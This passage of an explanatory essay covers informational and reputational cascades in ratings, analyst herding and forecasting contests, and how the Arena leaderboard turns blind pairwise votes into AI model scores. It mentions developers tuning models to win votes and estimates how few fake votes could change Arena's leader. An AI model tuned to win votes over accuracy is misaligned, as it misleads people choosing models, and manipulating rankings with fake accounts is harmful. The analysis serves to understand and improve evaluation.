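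The reaction to downvotes does not seem to be universal. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Their program cast random votes on new posts and comments, some immediately and some up to an hour later. After four days, it recorded the scores, excluding its own votes.

| | Items in the experiment | Effect of one upvote on final score | Effect of one downvote on final score |
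|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments | 96,486 | No clear effect on the average | −37.4% |

A few items with very high scores dominate Reddit's averages, so these percentages are rough. But the direction of a downvote's effect is clear for both posts and comments, and it contradicts the earlier finding. Sorting may explain the difference. Reddit moves low-scoring items down the page, where fewer people see them and can vote them back up. On the site in the earlier study, according to *Meta*, a forum post that quotes the paper, comments did not appear in order of popularity. A downvote there changed what people thought of a comment but not whether they saw it.

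Both experiments show that a score depends partly on its earlier values, which makes it a worse guide to whatever the voters were trying to judge. Neither measured whether the comments were true.

### Star ratings and product tests

Researchers can check product ratings against test results rather than more opinions. In *Navigating by the stars*, Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared Amazon's average user ratings for 1,272 products with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products side by side. The products came from 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms.

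A product with a higher user rating than another had only a 57% chance of also doing better in tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). User ratings also failed to predict resale prices, which should be higher for products that last. Shoppers nonetheless relied heavily on the average rating, whether it came from a few customers or many.

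Errors in Consumer Reports' tests explain only a little of its disagreement with user ratings. If it ranked one pair of products in ten the wrong way round, and its errors were independent of users' errors, 57% agreement would mean that user ratings pick the better product about 59% of the time.

Copying is only one possible cause. Most customers own one smoke alarm and never have a fire, so they can't tell whether it would work, let alone whether another would work better. Price and brand also affect ratings. When two products performed equally well in the tests, the one with the higher price or more prestigious brand tended to get more stars.

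The study provoked several published replies. Itamar Simonson argued in *Imperfect Progress* that user reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, that shoppers combine them with other sources, and that the study overstated its conclusions. He also questioned whether objective performance matters. Russell Winer and Peter Fader, who study marketing with statistical models, called the results neither insightful nor important. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein replied in *Star wars* that objective performance does matter, and that consumers trust average ratings as a measure of it far more than they should.

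Simonson's objection has some force for headphones, where a buyer's enjoyment matters a lot, but hardly any for a child's car seat, and advice is usually more like the car seat. *Should We Reach for the Stars* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) again found only a weak relationship between user ratings and Consumer Reports scores.

### Downloads, repository stars and usage tables

People who choose AI models can see similar counts, and most of them say little about how many people compared the alternatives.

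- Download totals rise whenever someone fetches a model's files. A company whose software automatically fetches a fresh copy every night adds to the total every day, although it chose the model only once.
- Repository stars are public bookmarks on sites where programmers share code. A star takes one click, the person who gives it need not have run the code, and some are fake.
- Usage tables usually add up tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One firm that processes millions of documents can outweigh thousands of people who each ask a question.

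These counts meet the main conditions for a cascade. Developers can see which models others chose but seldom the private tests behind those choices, and many sites let them sort models by popularity. A model's count rises by one whether a developer chose it after comparing five models on real work or took it from the top of the list without testing anything.

Whether the most-used models are also the most capable is a separate question. The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used*, an automated statistical analysis published in November 2026, addresses it with data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models. It compares the tokens each model processed over 30 days with the model's score on the Intelligence Index, a single number that the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests.

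Among 26 models, the analysis found no clear relationship between score and usage. The highest scorer, a version of Claude Opus 5.5, came fifth in usage, while GPT-6 Astra, the second-highest scorer, came twentieth. The most-used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, processed about twice as many tokens as the top scorer despite a below-average score. Using a lower-scoring model is not necessarily a mistake, since a cheap model may be good enough for tasks such as sorting emails.

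However, the analysis covers only 26 models, too few to rule out a substantial relationship between score and use. Its best estimate is that a model scoring ten points higher gets 14% less use, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% less to 49% more. Adjusting for price changes the estimate to 25% more use, with an interval from roughly half as much use to more than three times as much.

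The choice of models may also have hidden a link between scores and usage. Artificial Analysis has scored 36 of the models on OpenRouter, but OpenRouter publishes usage only for each day's top 50 models, and ten of the 36 never made that list during the 30 days. A weak model needs some other advantage, such as a low price, to make the list, while a strong model does not. Weak models with no other advantage are therefore missing from the data, and they are the ones that would show poor scores going together with low usage.

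In the earlier example of nine imaginary advisors, followers could see both accuracy and appeal and weighted them equally, and the correlation between accuracy and follower count was 0.71. If a website listed only the six advisors with the most followers, the correlation among those six would be 0.50. Accuracy would then explain a quarter of the differences in follower counts instead of half, even though the relationship across all nine had not changed.

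The OpenRouter list probably weakens the relationship in the same way, though removing ten of 36 models would not by itself eliminate a strong relationship. Many weaker models never received a score, which narrows the range further. The data also cannot show whether developers copy one another, because developers who all respond to the same low price will choose the same model independently.

Researchers would have better evidence if they had usage figures for every scored model, even those with little use, and followed the same developers over time. If a company released a more accurate version of a model at the same price and speed, researchers could see how many developers switched and how soon. To measure copying, a hosting site could repeat the Music Lab experiment by hiding the counts from a random half of its visitors. A ranking based on those visitors' choices would also be more informative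 for everyone else.

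## How concern for reputation makes advisors and buyers conform

People in an informational cascade copy others who may know more, because they want the right answer. But people also go along with a crowd they privately think is wrong, because they could lose a client or a job by disagreeing in public. In a reputational cascade, one person after another publicly agrees to protect their standing, whatever they believe.

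*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how informational and reputational cascades can both spread alarm about pollution. In a reputational cascade, ambitious journalists or politicians denounce the company responsible for a spill, and the first people to notice join in to look virtuous. Their criticism draws in others who care about their reputations, and the number of critics can grow without anyone changing their mind.

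People may conform even before anyone pressures them. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may still exaggerate the danger, in case the public later decides it was serious. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance. In exchange, the official gives up the chance to be known as one of the first to judge the spill correctly. Conforming also saves effort, because people expect dissenters to explain themselves at length but rarely ask this of someone who repeats the common view.

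### Telling the two kinds of cascade apart

Both kinds look the same from outside, and Kuran and Sunstein think most real cascades involve both motives. A secret ballot can help separate the motives. People who sincerely learned from others should give the same answer in private as in public, while people protecting their reputations may not. Kuran and Sunstein cite a study in which many white students criticized essays less when they believed black students had written them. The difference disappeared, and sometimes reversed, in settings that ruled out communication between the two groups. The students may have had several motives, but the change suggests that their public comments were partly meant to make a good impression.

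The ballot has to come early because when doubters stop speaking up, other people hear fewer doubts and may lose their own. A late ballot could then record sincere agreement that began as pretence.

Researchers could also tell people that the earlier choosers had no evidence. Someone who wants the truth should then stop copying them, but someone who fears standing out has no reason to stop while everyone else continues. Or researchers could compare people who have similar information but different amounts to lose. Nobody in the Music Lab experiment had to defend a download to an employer, so reputation probably mattered much less there than it does among professional advisors.

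### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations can have good reason to ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out the model step by step, and the numbers below come from its formulas.

Suppose two advisors, A and B, publicly advise clients on an investment that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Half of all advisors are skilled. A skilled advisor's research is right 80% of the time, and an unskilled advisor's only 50%. Neither the advisors nor the clients know who is skilled. Clients see what each advisor recommends and how the investment turns out, then revise their opinion of each advisor's skill. The advisors care only about how skilled clients think they are.

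The model also assumes that skilled advisors make the same mistakes. They study the same facts, so their research always points the same way, even when it is wrong. Unskilled advisors' research is random noise.

A goes first and follows the research, advising against the investment. B's research favours it. If clients expect B to follow the research too, they will end up with these estimates of the chance that B is skilled, having started at 50%:

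| | B turns out right | B turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B agreed with A | 65% | 46% |
| B disagreed with A | 53% | 13% |

Disagreement hurts B because it proves that A and B are not both skilled. At the start, four possibilities were equally likely: both are skilled, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Disagreement rules out the first, and B is skilled in only one of the remaining three. B's reputation therefore barely improves even when B is right and A is wrong.

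B's research and A's advice cancel out, so B thinks each outcome is equally likely. B expects an average reputation of 33% from disagreeing and about 56% from agreeing, so B agrees. Clients who understand this learn nothing from B's agreement and leave B's reputation at 50%. But they would still take disagreement as a sign that B's research contradicted A's advice, so B keeps copying A.

When B copies A, clients lose a warning. If both advisors followed their own research, they would agree 62.5% of the time and be right in 74% of those cases. When they disagreed, clients would know that the investment was as likely to be bad as good. Instead, they always hear the same advice from both, and it is right only 65% of the time.

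### Who can afford to disagree

Scharfstein and Stein thought that advisors would herd only if skilled advisors tended to make the same mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, clients judge B only on whether B was right, and at even odds B gains nothing by copying. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that this result depends on the odds being exactly even at the start.

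Suppose instead that everyone knows the investment has a 55% chance of success, and A recommends it. B's contrary research cancels out A's advice, which leaves the chance at 55%, so B is more likely to look skilled by agreeing. An honest advisor who was asked only which outcome was more likely would also say success, so B's agreement doesn't reveal B's motive. But the motive matters if failure costs clients twice what success earns them, because the investment is then a bad bet and B still recommends it to look skilled.

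Advisors who know something about their own skill are freer to disagree. In the even-odds example, suppose some advisors have private signs that they are skilled. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, these advisors will follow their own research if the signs imply at least a 67% chance that they are skilled, or 55% if skilled advisors' mistakes are independent. But some less promising advisors will then contradict A just to look skilled.

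### What happens to analysts who stand out

Security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage firms, are a good test case because their forecasts, the consensus and the actual earnings are all on record. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among analysts with similar accuracy, inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus.

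Inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early and revised their forecasts more often. Some of this behavior may be learning, since a beginner has good reason to wait for better-informed colleagues. Learning doesn't explain why employers punished boldness even among equally accurate analysts, though employers may have seen faults in an analyst's work that the accuracy measure didn't capture.

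Similar forecasts alone are weak evidence that analysts worry about their reputations. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* lists informational, reputational and naive herding as possible reasons analysts' forecasts are correlated. In naive herding, people treat each earlier forecast as independent evidence, forgetting that the forecaster may also have copied others. The job losses are more useful evidence because they show what analysts risked by standing out.

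Later research shows that the direction of a bold forecast matters. Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a high-status brokerage, but that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell. Optimism also mattered more during the stock-market boom. An employer that profits from selling shares has reason to forgive an analyst for being more optimistic than the consensus.

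Obvious copying can hurt a career too. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, Oya Altinkiliç found that analysts were less likely to be promoted and more likely to move down if their reports were too optimistic or too bold, or if they simply repeated earlier reports or company news. Top banks punished such analysts more than other banks. Analysts therefore seem safest when their forecasts are close to the consensus but look like their own work.

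### Contests that reward exaggeration

Staying close to the consensus is a poor strategy for a forecaster who needs to come first. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, so first place is worth much more than second. Forecasters may therefore exaggerate their differences from the consensus, hoping to be the only one who is right.

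Suppose two weather forecasters both believe there is a 70% chance of rain, and a prize goes to whoever gives the higher probability to what actually happens. If both say 70%, they share the prize. If one says 71% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. The other then does better by saying 72%, and so on until both say 100%. Both still believe there is a 30% chance that it will stay dry, but anyone who takes their forecasts literally will think rain is certain.

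*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident when they exaggerate their certainty to win a contest. A client who knows about the contest can correct for the exaggeration, but a television viewer usually can't tell whether a pundit's certainty is sincere.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare the two incentives in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one forecaster's research points to 4%. Giving both equal weight, the forecaster expects 3%. If the forecaster predicts 3% and clients assume the forecast is honest, they will infer that the research pointed to 4% and mark the forecaster down if growth is only 3%. The forecaster therefore predicts 2.5%, so that clients will infer that the research pointed to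 3%.

Shading forecasts towards the common view works only while clients are fooled. Once clients expect the shading and allow for it, forecasts are no longer biased, but they become vaguer because clients cannot trust fine distinctions. Forecasts in a winner-take-all contest are instead too spread out.

Exaggeration can nonetheless make a crowd more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) model forecasters who have both shared and private information and compete to be closest to the result. They exaggerate their private information, which improves the average forecast.

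Averaging forecasts removes private errors but not shared ones. Suppose 100 forecasters have all read the same report and each has done independent research, with a typical error of one percentage point in the report and in each forecaster's research. If forecasters give the two sources equal weight, the typical individual error is 0.71 points, and the error of the average is 0.50, nearly all of it from the report. If a contest pushes them to put three-quarters of the weight on their own research, the individual error rises to 0.79, but the error of the average falls to 0.26.

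The contest therefore helps people who average many forecasts and hurts those who follow one forecaster.

### Which incentive applies to whom

A tipster building an audience online is mostly in a contest. Opening an account is free, no employer can fire the tipster after a bad month, and a lucky bold call may attract thousands of followers. A junior analyst has a salary to lose and a boss who can compare every forecast with the consensus, so conforming is safer. An analyst with a strong record has more freedom to depart from it. Research supports this account of analysts' careers, but the account of tipsters is an inference from how they earn their living.

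AI developers seem to face both incentives. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models. Once rivals do this, a developer that leaves out its rank may seem to be hiding a bad one, which gives it a reason to conform. But only one developer at a time can announce first place, which gives each a reason to tune its models for whatever wins votes.

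The value of first place is less clear. The OpenRouter data showed no clear link between a model's score and its usage, but those scores came from tests rather than Arena votes, and launch announcements are also aimed at investors, journalists and potential employees. The announcements show that developers consider the rank worth advertising, but not whom it persuades.

### Defending an AI purchase by its rank

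A manager who buys an AI system for an employer is an advisor too, and may worry about being wrong alone. Suppose the top-ranked model would fail badly in 12% of cases like this company's, while a lower-ranked model that did better in the manager's own tests would fail badly in 10%. Suppose also that the manager would get the blame for one in five failures of the top-ranked model, because the manager can say that everyone rated it highly, but for four in five failures of the lower-ranked model.

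The manager's risk of blame is then 2.4% with the top-ranked model and 8% with the better, lower-ranked one. The lower-ranked model would have to fail in no more than 3% of cases to be as safe for the manager. The rank works like Kuran and Sunstein's reputational insurance, but the employer gets a worse model.

This example extends the theory of reputational herding to AI purchases and uses invented numbers. Developers' habit of citing ranks is documented, but it is an inference that buyers use those ranks to protect themselves, or that an investor might cite a company's rank to reassure partners about a risky deal.

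Buyers can also have better reasons to choose a popular model. Testing takes time, and a rank may be the best evidence a small company has. Kuran and Sunstein also describe networking cascades, in which a product such as email becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A widely used model may work with more software, and new employees may already know how to use it. Buyers get these benefits even if a less popular model gives more accurate answers.

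Researchers could find out which motive matters by asking managers which model they would choose if nobody would know who chose it, then comparing the answers with what they bought. An employer can reduce the pressure to conform by asking for the manager's test results before the purchase and judging the decision on that evidence, even if the model later fails. A manager who had tested the lower-ranked model carefully would then have a better defence than one who had only looked up the rankings.

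## How blind votes become a ranking of AI models

The Arena ranks that developers advertise start with questions from the public. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard.

### From a prompt to a vote

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure as it worked in 2023 and 2024. A visitor wrote a prompt and received two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B, from two models that the site had picked. The visitor could continue the conversation, then vote for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site hid the models' names until the visitor had voted. This kind of blind choice between two models' answers is called a pairwise vote.

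Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), explain how the site picks the two models for each vote. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, though Arena may show new and leading ones more often. At least one of the two is always public, while the other may be an unreleased model that its developer is testing under an anonymous label. Arena lists a public model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

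Blind voting prevents some of the errors that affect star ratings and follower counts. Amazon customers gave more stars to prestigious brands, but Arena voters don't know which company's model wrote each answer. Like the Music Lab participants who chose songs without seeing download counts, Arena voters also see no running total, so an early lead can't attract more votes. Herding can still happen later, when people choose a model because it tops the published leaderboard.

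Hiding the names doesn't help voters judge the answers. Someone who asks how a tax rule works usually doesn't know the rule, and may prefer the wrong answer because it is clearer or better formatted. Hiding the names also doesn't make the voters typical of the people who use AI. In the public records for 2023 and 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes studied. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some of the most active voters may be whole offices or universities.

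Some early evidence suggests that the crowd judges well. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper that introduced the site, by Chiang and colleagues, showed that its votes agree with expert judgment. But the 2024 paper dealt with much weaker models. If today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, amateurs may now find it harder to see what an expert would see.

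### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength score. If models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

As in chess ratings, a 400-point gap means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning. It wins 64% of the time with a 100-point gap and 52% with a 15-point gap.

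Arena's software calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 65 of 100. The best-fitting scores put A about 60 points above B, and B about 60 points above C. With these gaps, A is expected to beat B 58.5% of the time, B to beat C equally often, and A to beat C 66.5% of the time. These rates differ slightly from the recorded votes, but they give each model the same total number of wins: 125 for A, 100 for B and 75 for C.

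Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Arena therefore needed a fixed point, and set the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, so the 64% and 52% include half of the ties. Arena's version of the leaderboard without ties shows about a quarter fewer votes for the leading models. If a quarter of votes are ties, a model with a 100-point lead on the main leaderboard wins about 69% of the votes that pick a winner, and a model with a 15-point lead wins about 53%.

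### The top ten in November 2026

The table shows the leaders for 9 to 15 November. The scores, error margins and vote counts come from Arena. Most of the names come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
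| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
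| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

The last column shows what Arena calls the rank spread. Arena finds a model's worst possible rank by assuming that its score is at the bottom of its error range and that every other model's score is at the top of its own. Gemini 4 Carbon's score could be as low as 1,516, while Argon's could be as high as 1,527 and Muse Wonder's as high as 1,517, so Carbon could be third.

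Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, so the first eight models are tied, since any of them could be third. This rule is very cautious. The gap between Carbon and Muse Wonder is 15 points, and the margin on that gap is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, if the models' margins are the usual 95% ones and the errors are independent. The two Gemini models therefore probably win more votes than the rest, though the data can't show which of them is better liked.

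The differences are also small in practice. The tenth-place model was 29 points behind the first, so it would get about 46% of the votes in a direct contest between them, counting ties as half. OpenAI's highest-placed model was 23rd, but it was only 41 points behind the leader and would get 44% against it.

A week later, two new models had joined the top ten, and the gap between first and tenth had shrunk to 26 points. IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth that week, both with 1,503 points. Arena's own page for 22 November listed them in the opposite order, one point apart.

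A model can also fall in rank without getting worse. IT之家 reported in early September that Claude Fable 5 was first, with 1,507 points. By 22 November it was sixth, with 1,504. The three-point drop was smaller than the score's margin of error, and most of the models above it in November had not been on the list in September.

Halving a model's margin of error takes about four times as many votes. Carbon's margin is 10 points after 4,273 votes, and Argon's is 5 points after 20,779. At the same rate, a model with Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes would have a margin of about 21 points, which is most of the gap between first and tenth place. If Carbon's true lead over Argon were four points, it would take roughly 60,000 votes for each model to distinguish that lead from chance.

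### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because there are far too many combinations to try them all, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the scores. In older Arena data, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) was enough to change the leader.

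Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding and reversing votes. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they could change the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. Random changes of similar size hardly affected the ranking.

These results mostly show that the leaders were nearly tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found much the same in basketball, where removing 24 of 109,892 results changed the top team. This means that the two best teams were close, not that basketball scores are unreliable. When the researchers required the new leader to be ahead by more than the margin of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average.

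A ranking with a clear leader is harder to overturn. Changing the leader in MT-Bench, a smaller test with set questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully written prompts. But they found that stability also depends on the gaps between scores, so a bigger lead may be part of the reason.

On the November leaderboard, where Carbon has 4,273 votes, we roughly estimate that each win Arena removed from its record would lower its score by about 0.08 points. Removing about 50 wins would erase its four-point lead over Argon, as would turning 25 wins into losses. Fifty votes is about 1% of Carbon's total, a far larger share than in the older data but still small enough that someone might be tempted to change the ranking with fake accounts.

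### What one score per model assumes

A single score for each model implies a strong prediction about pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the formula multiplies the two odds to get 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time.

This multiplication rule follows from Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with an example about music. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so most listeners may agree on which is better. When they compare either recording with a different piece, the choice is a matter of taste and the votes are closer to even.

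AI companies release many near-copies of their models, such as updated versions or different sizes. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether Debreu's objection applies to these near-copies, using 1.8 million Arena votes cast on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They left out ties and checked the Bradley-Terry predictions against votes between related models.

| Pair of models | How decisive the votes were, relative to unrelated pairs | 95% interval |
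|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 times | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 times | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A figure of 1.37 means that people voted as if the gap between the scores were 37% larger. A better version that the formula predicts will win 55% of the votes wins 57%, and one predicted to win 70% wins 76%. Based on results against other models, the large version of Llama 3 would be expected to beat the small one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes.

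A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, with figures of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Related models also tied more often. When Bakshi and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each model, as Arena does, the 2024 figures fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so the error on the main leaderboard is about half as large as it appears in the table.

Correcting for this error barely changes the ranking, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. In the 2024 data, the average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8. The error matters more to a company deciding whether its new version is better than its old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other models would leave an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many the company collected.

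### What happens when similar models join

In the earlier example with A, B and C, scores and total wins gave the same ranking. This always happens when every pair meets equally often, because a higher score then means more expected wins. Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and each candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

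A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that an extra candidate can change who wins. Suppose A beats B in 52 of 100 votes. B's developer then releases B2, a slightly worse copy of B. The two are so similar that most voters notice B2's flaws, and B beats it in 70 of 100 votes. A beats B2 in only 55, because voters are choosing between two different styles. The Borda count adds up each model's votes, which gives B 118 and A 107, so B now ranks first.

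| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52 | 55 | 107 |
| B | 48 | – | 70 | 118 |
| B2 | 45 | 30 | – | 75 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and most voters still prefer A to B. B would also have the highest Bradley-Terry score.

On the real leaderboard, hundreds of other models dilute this effect. The shifts of up to 8 points in the 2024 data show its size better than the example does. But in mid-November only six points separated fourth place from eighth, and Anthropic held all five places, so even a small effect could change the order there.

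Oyarhoseini and colleagues report that removing one influential model can also reorder much of the ranking. Arena retires models that have newer versions or cheaper, better rivals, and publishes a list of the retired models. It reweights the votes so that scores don't depend on how often each pair meets. Reweighting can't fully correct for removals if results depend on the type of opponent, because a model that does especially well against one type will lose points when Arena retires those opponents.

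Arena's voters never choose among three answers, so their votes can't show whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from the model it resembles. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with AI judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four other models chose the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments. When the third answer came from a near-copy of one of the first two models, instead of an unrelated model of similar strength, the odds of choosing the other model over the copied one rose by about 10%. If those two models had been evenly matched, the other model would then win about 52.5% of the choices between them.

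Some of this effect occurs because related models are good at the same prompts. Within individual prompts, the increase in the odds was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. The judges were AI models, and people may choose differently.

A single score also averages over different kinds of questions. IT之家 reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had entered Arena's front-end web development ranking in first place, 35 points ahead of the next model. In mid-November, no OpenAI model was in the top 20 of Arena's general text leaderboard. Someone who wants help building a website would learn little from the general ranking.

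### Two biases that blind voting did not prevent

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of users' chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. It started counting votes from these battles towards the rankings on 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The battles add many longer and harder prompts, including more coding questions.

Arena found two biases in these votes. People favored Model A, whose answer appeared on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The names were hidden, but the earlier replies may still have given one side an advantage, for instance by matching its style.

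To correct the biases, Arena added two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, one for this type of battle and one for a company match. Suppose two equally strong models are compared many times in these battles, and the one on the left wins 53% of the votes. Without a correction, the formula would rate the model on the left 21 points higher. The added term accounts for those 21 points, so the model's position doesn't raise its rating.

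Random placement would also cancel most of the position bias over thousands of votes, since each model would appear on the left about half the time. The company bias is a bigger threat to the ranking, because a company whose models start more conversations would benefit more from it.

The correction for company matches may also remove some real preferences. People already chatting with a company's model may like its answers more than other people do, and would vote for a similar model even in a fresh conversation. Arena could test whether these existing tastes explain the votes by having a randomly chosen model write the earlier replies. If people still favored that model's company, their tastes could not be the reason.

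### Voters who become harder to please

Bradley-Terry scores measure which answer people prefer, and a model can win that comparison with an answer nobody would want to use. The formula accepts only wins, losses and ties, so a vote for "both are bad" can count only as a tie. It then affects the ranking in the same way as a tie between two excellent answers.

Chen and colleagues studied the "both are bad" votes separately to find out whether people were becoming harder to please. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. Some of these models were versions labeled with a date, which companies promise not to alter, and others had public files.

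For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from a typical level of about 17%. Fourteen pairs were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

The relative judgments were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not rise or fall, even though "both are bad" votes increased by 1.91 points a month. That share did drop in the first months after May 2023, but the votes then were few and covered only a small set of early models.

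Individual voters became harsher over time, so the change doesn't seem to come only from impatient new voters replacing the original enthusiasts. Among people who voted over at least a month, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 1.90 points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared a voter's judgments of the same pair at different times, the increase was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, with their first recorded vote on a given pair 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month.

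People may also have started asking harder questions. Adjusting for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts reduced the increase only slightly, to 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. The records included labels such as "complex" or "needs domain knowledge" but not the prompts, so questions could have become harder in ways the labels missed. Those changes would have to matter far more than everything the labels recorded to explain the whole increase.

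The average model on the site gained 245 points over the period, yet voters rejected both answers slightly more often, in 20.6% of battles in August 2024 compared with 19.4% in May 2023. The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's expectations. This seems to have happened gradually, since seeing a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next.

A company that watches only its approval ratings could therefore conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. Chen and colleagues suggest using other unchanged models as a reference. They took the monthly change in "both are bad" votes on a given model's pairs and subtracted the change on other pairs, which reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A site could make a similar comparison by keeping a few old models in circulation and publishing how often voters reject their answers,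 alongside the rates for new models.

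## Why the answer people prefer may be wrong

Arena voters who don't know which answer is right can still see which one is clearer, more detailed, better laid out or friendlier, so style can outweigh a large difference in accuracy.

Suppose model A gets 10% of questions wrong and model B gets 20% wrong. A voter who spots an error in only one of the two answers picks the other answer. Otherwise the voter chooses by style and prefers B 55% of the time. If voters catch one error in five, B wins about 54% of the votes. B stays ahead until voters catch nearly four errors in five, even though it makes twice as many errors as A.

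### Satisfied patients and well-liked professors

People rated human advisors long before they rated chatbots, and researchers have compared some of those ratings with what happened years later. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who rated their health care overall and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and took time with them. The researchers tracked participants' medical care over the following year and, for 36,428 of them, deaths up to the end of 2006.

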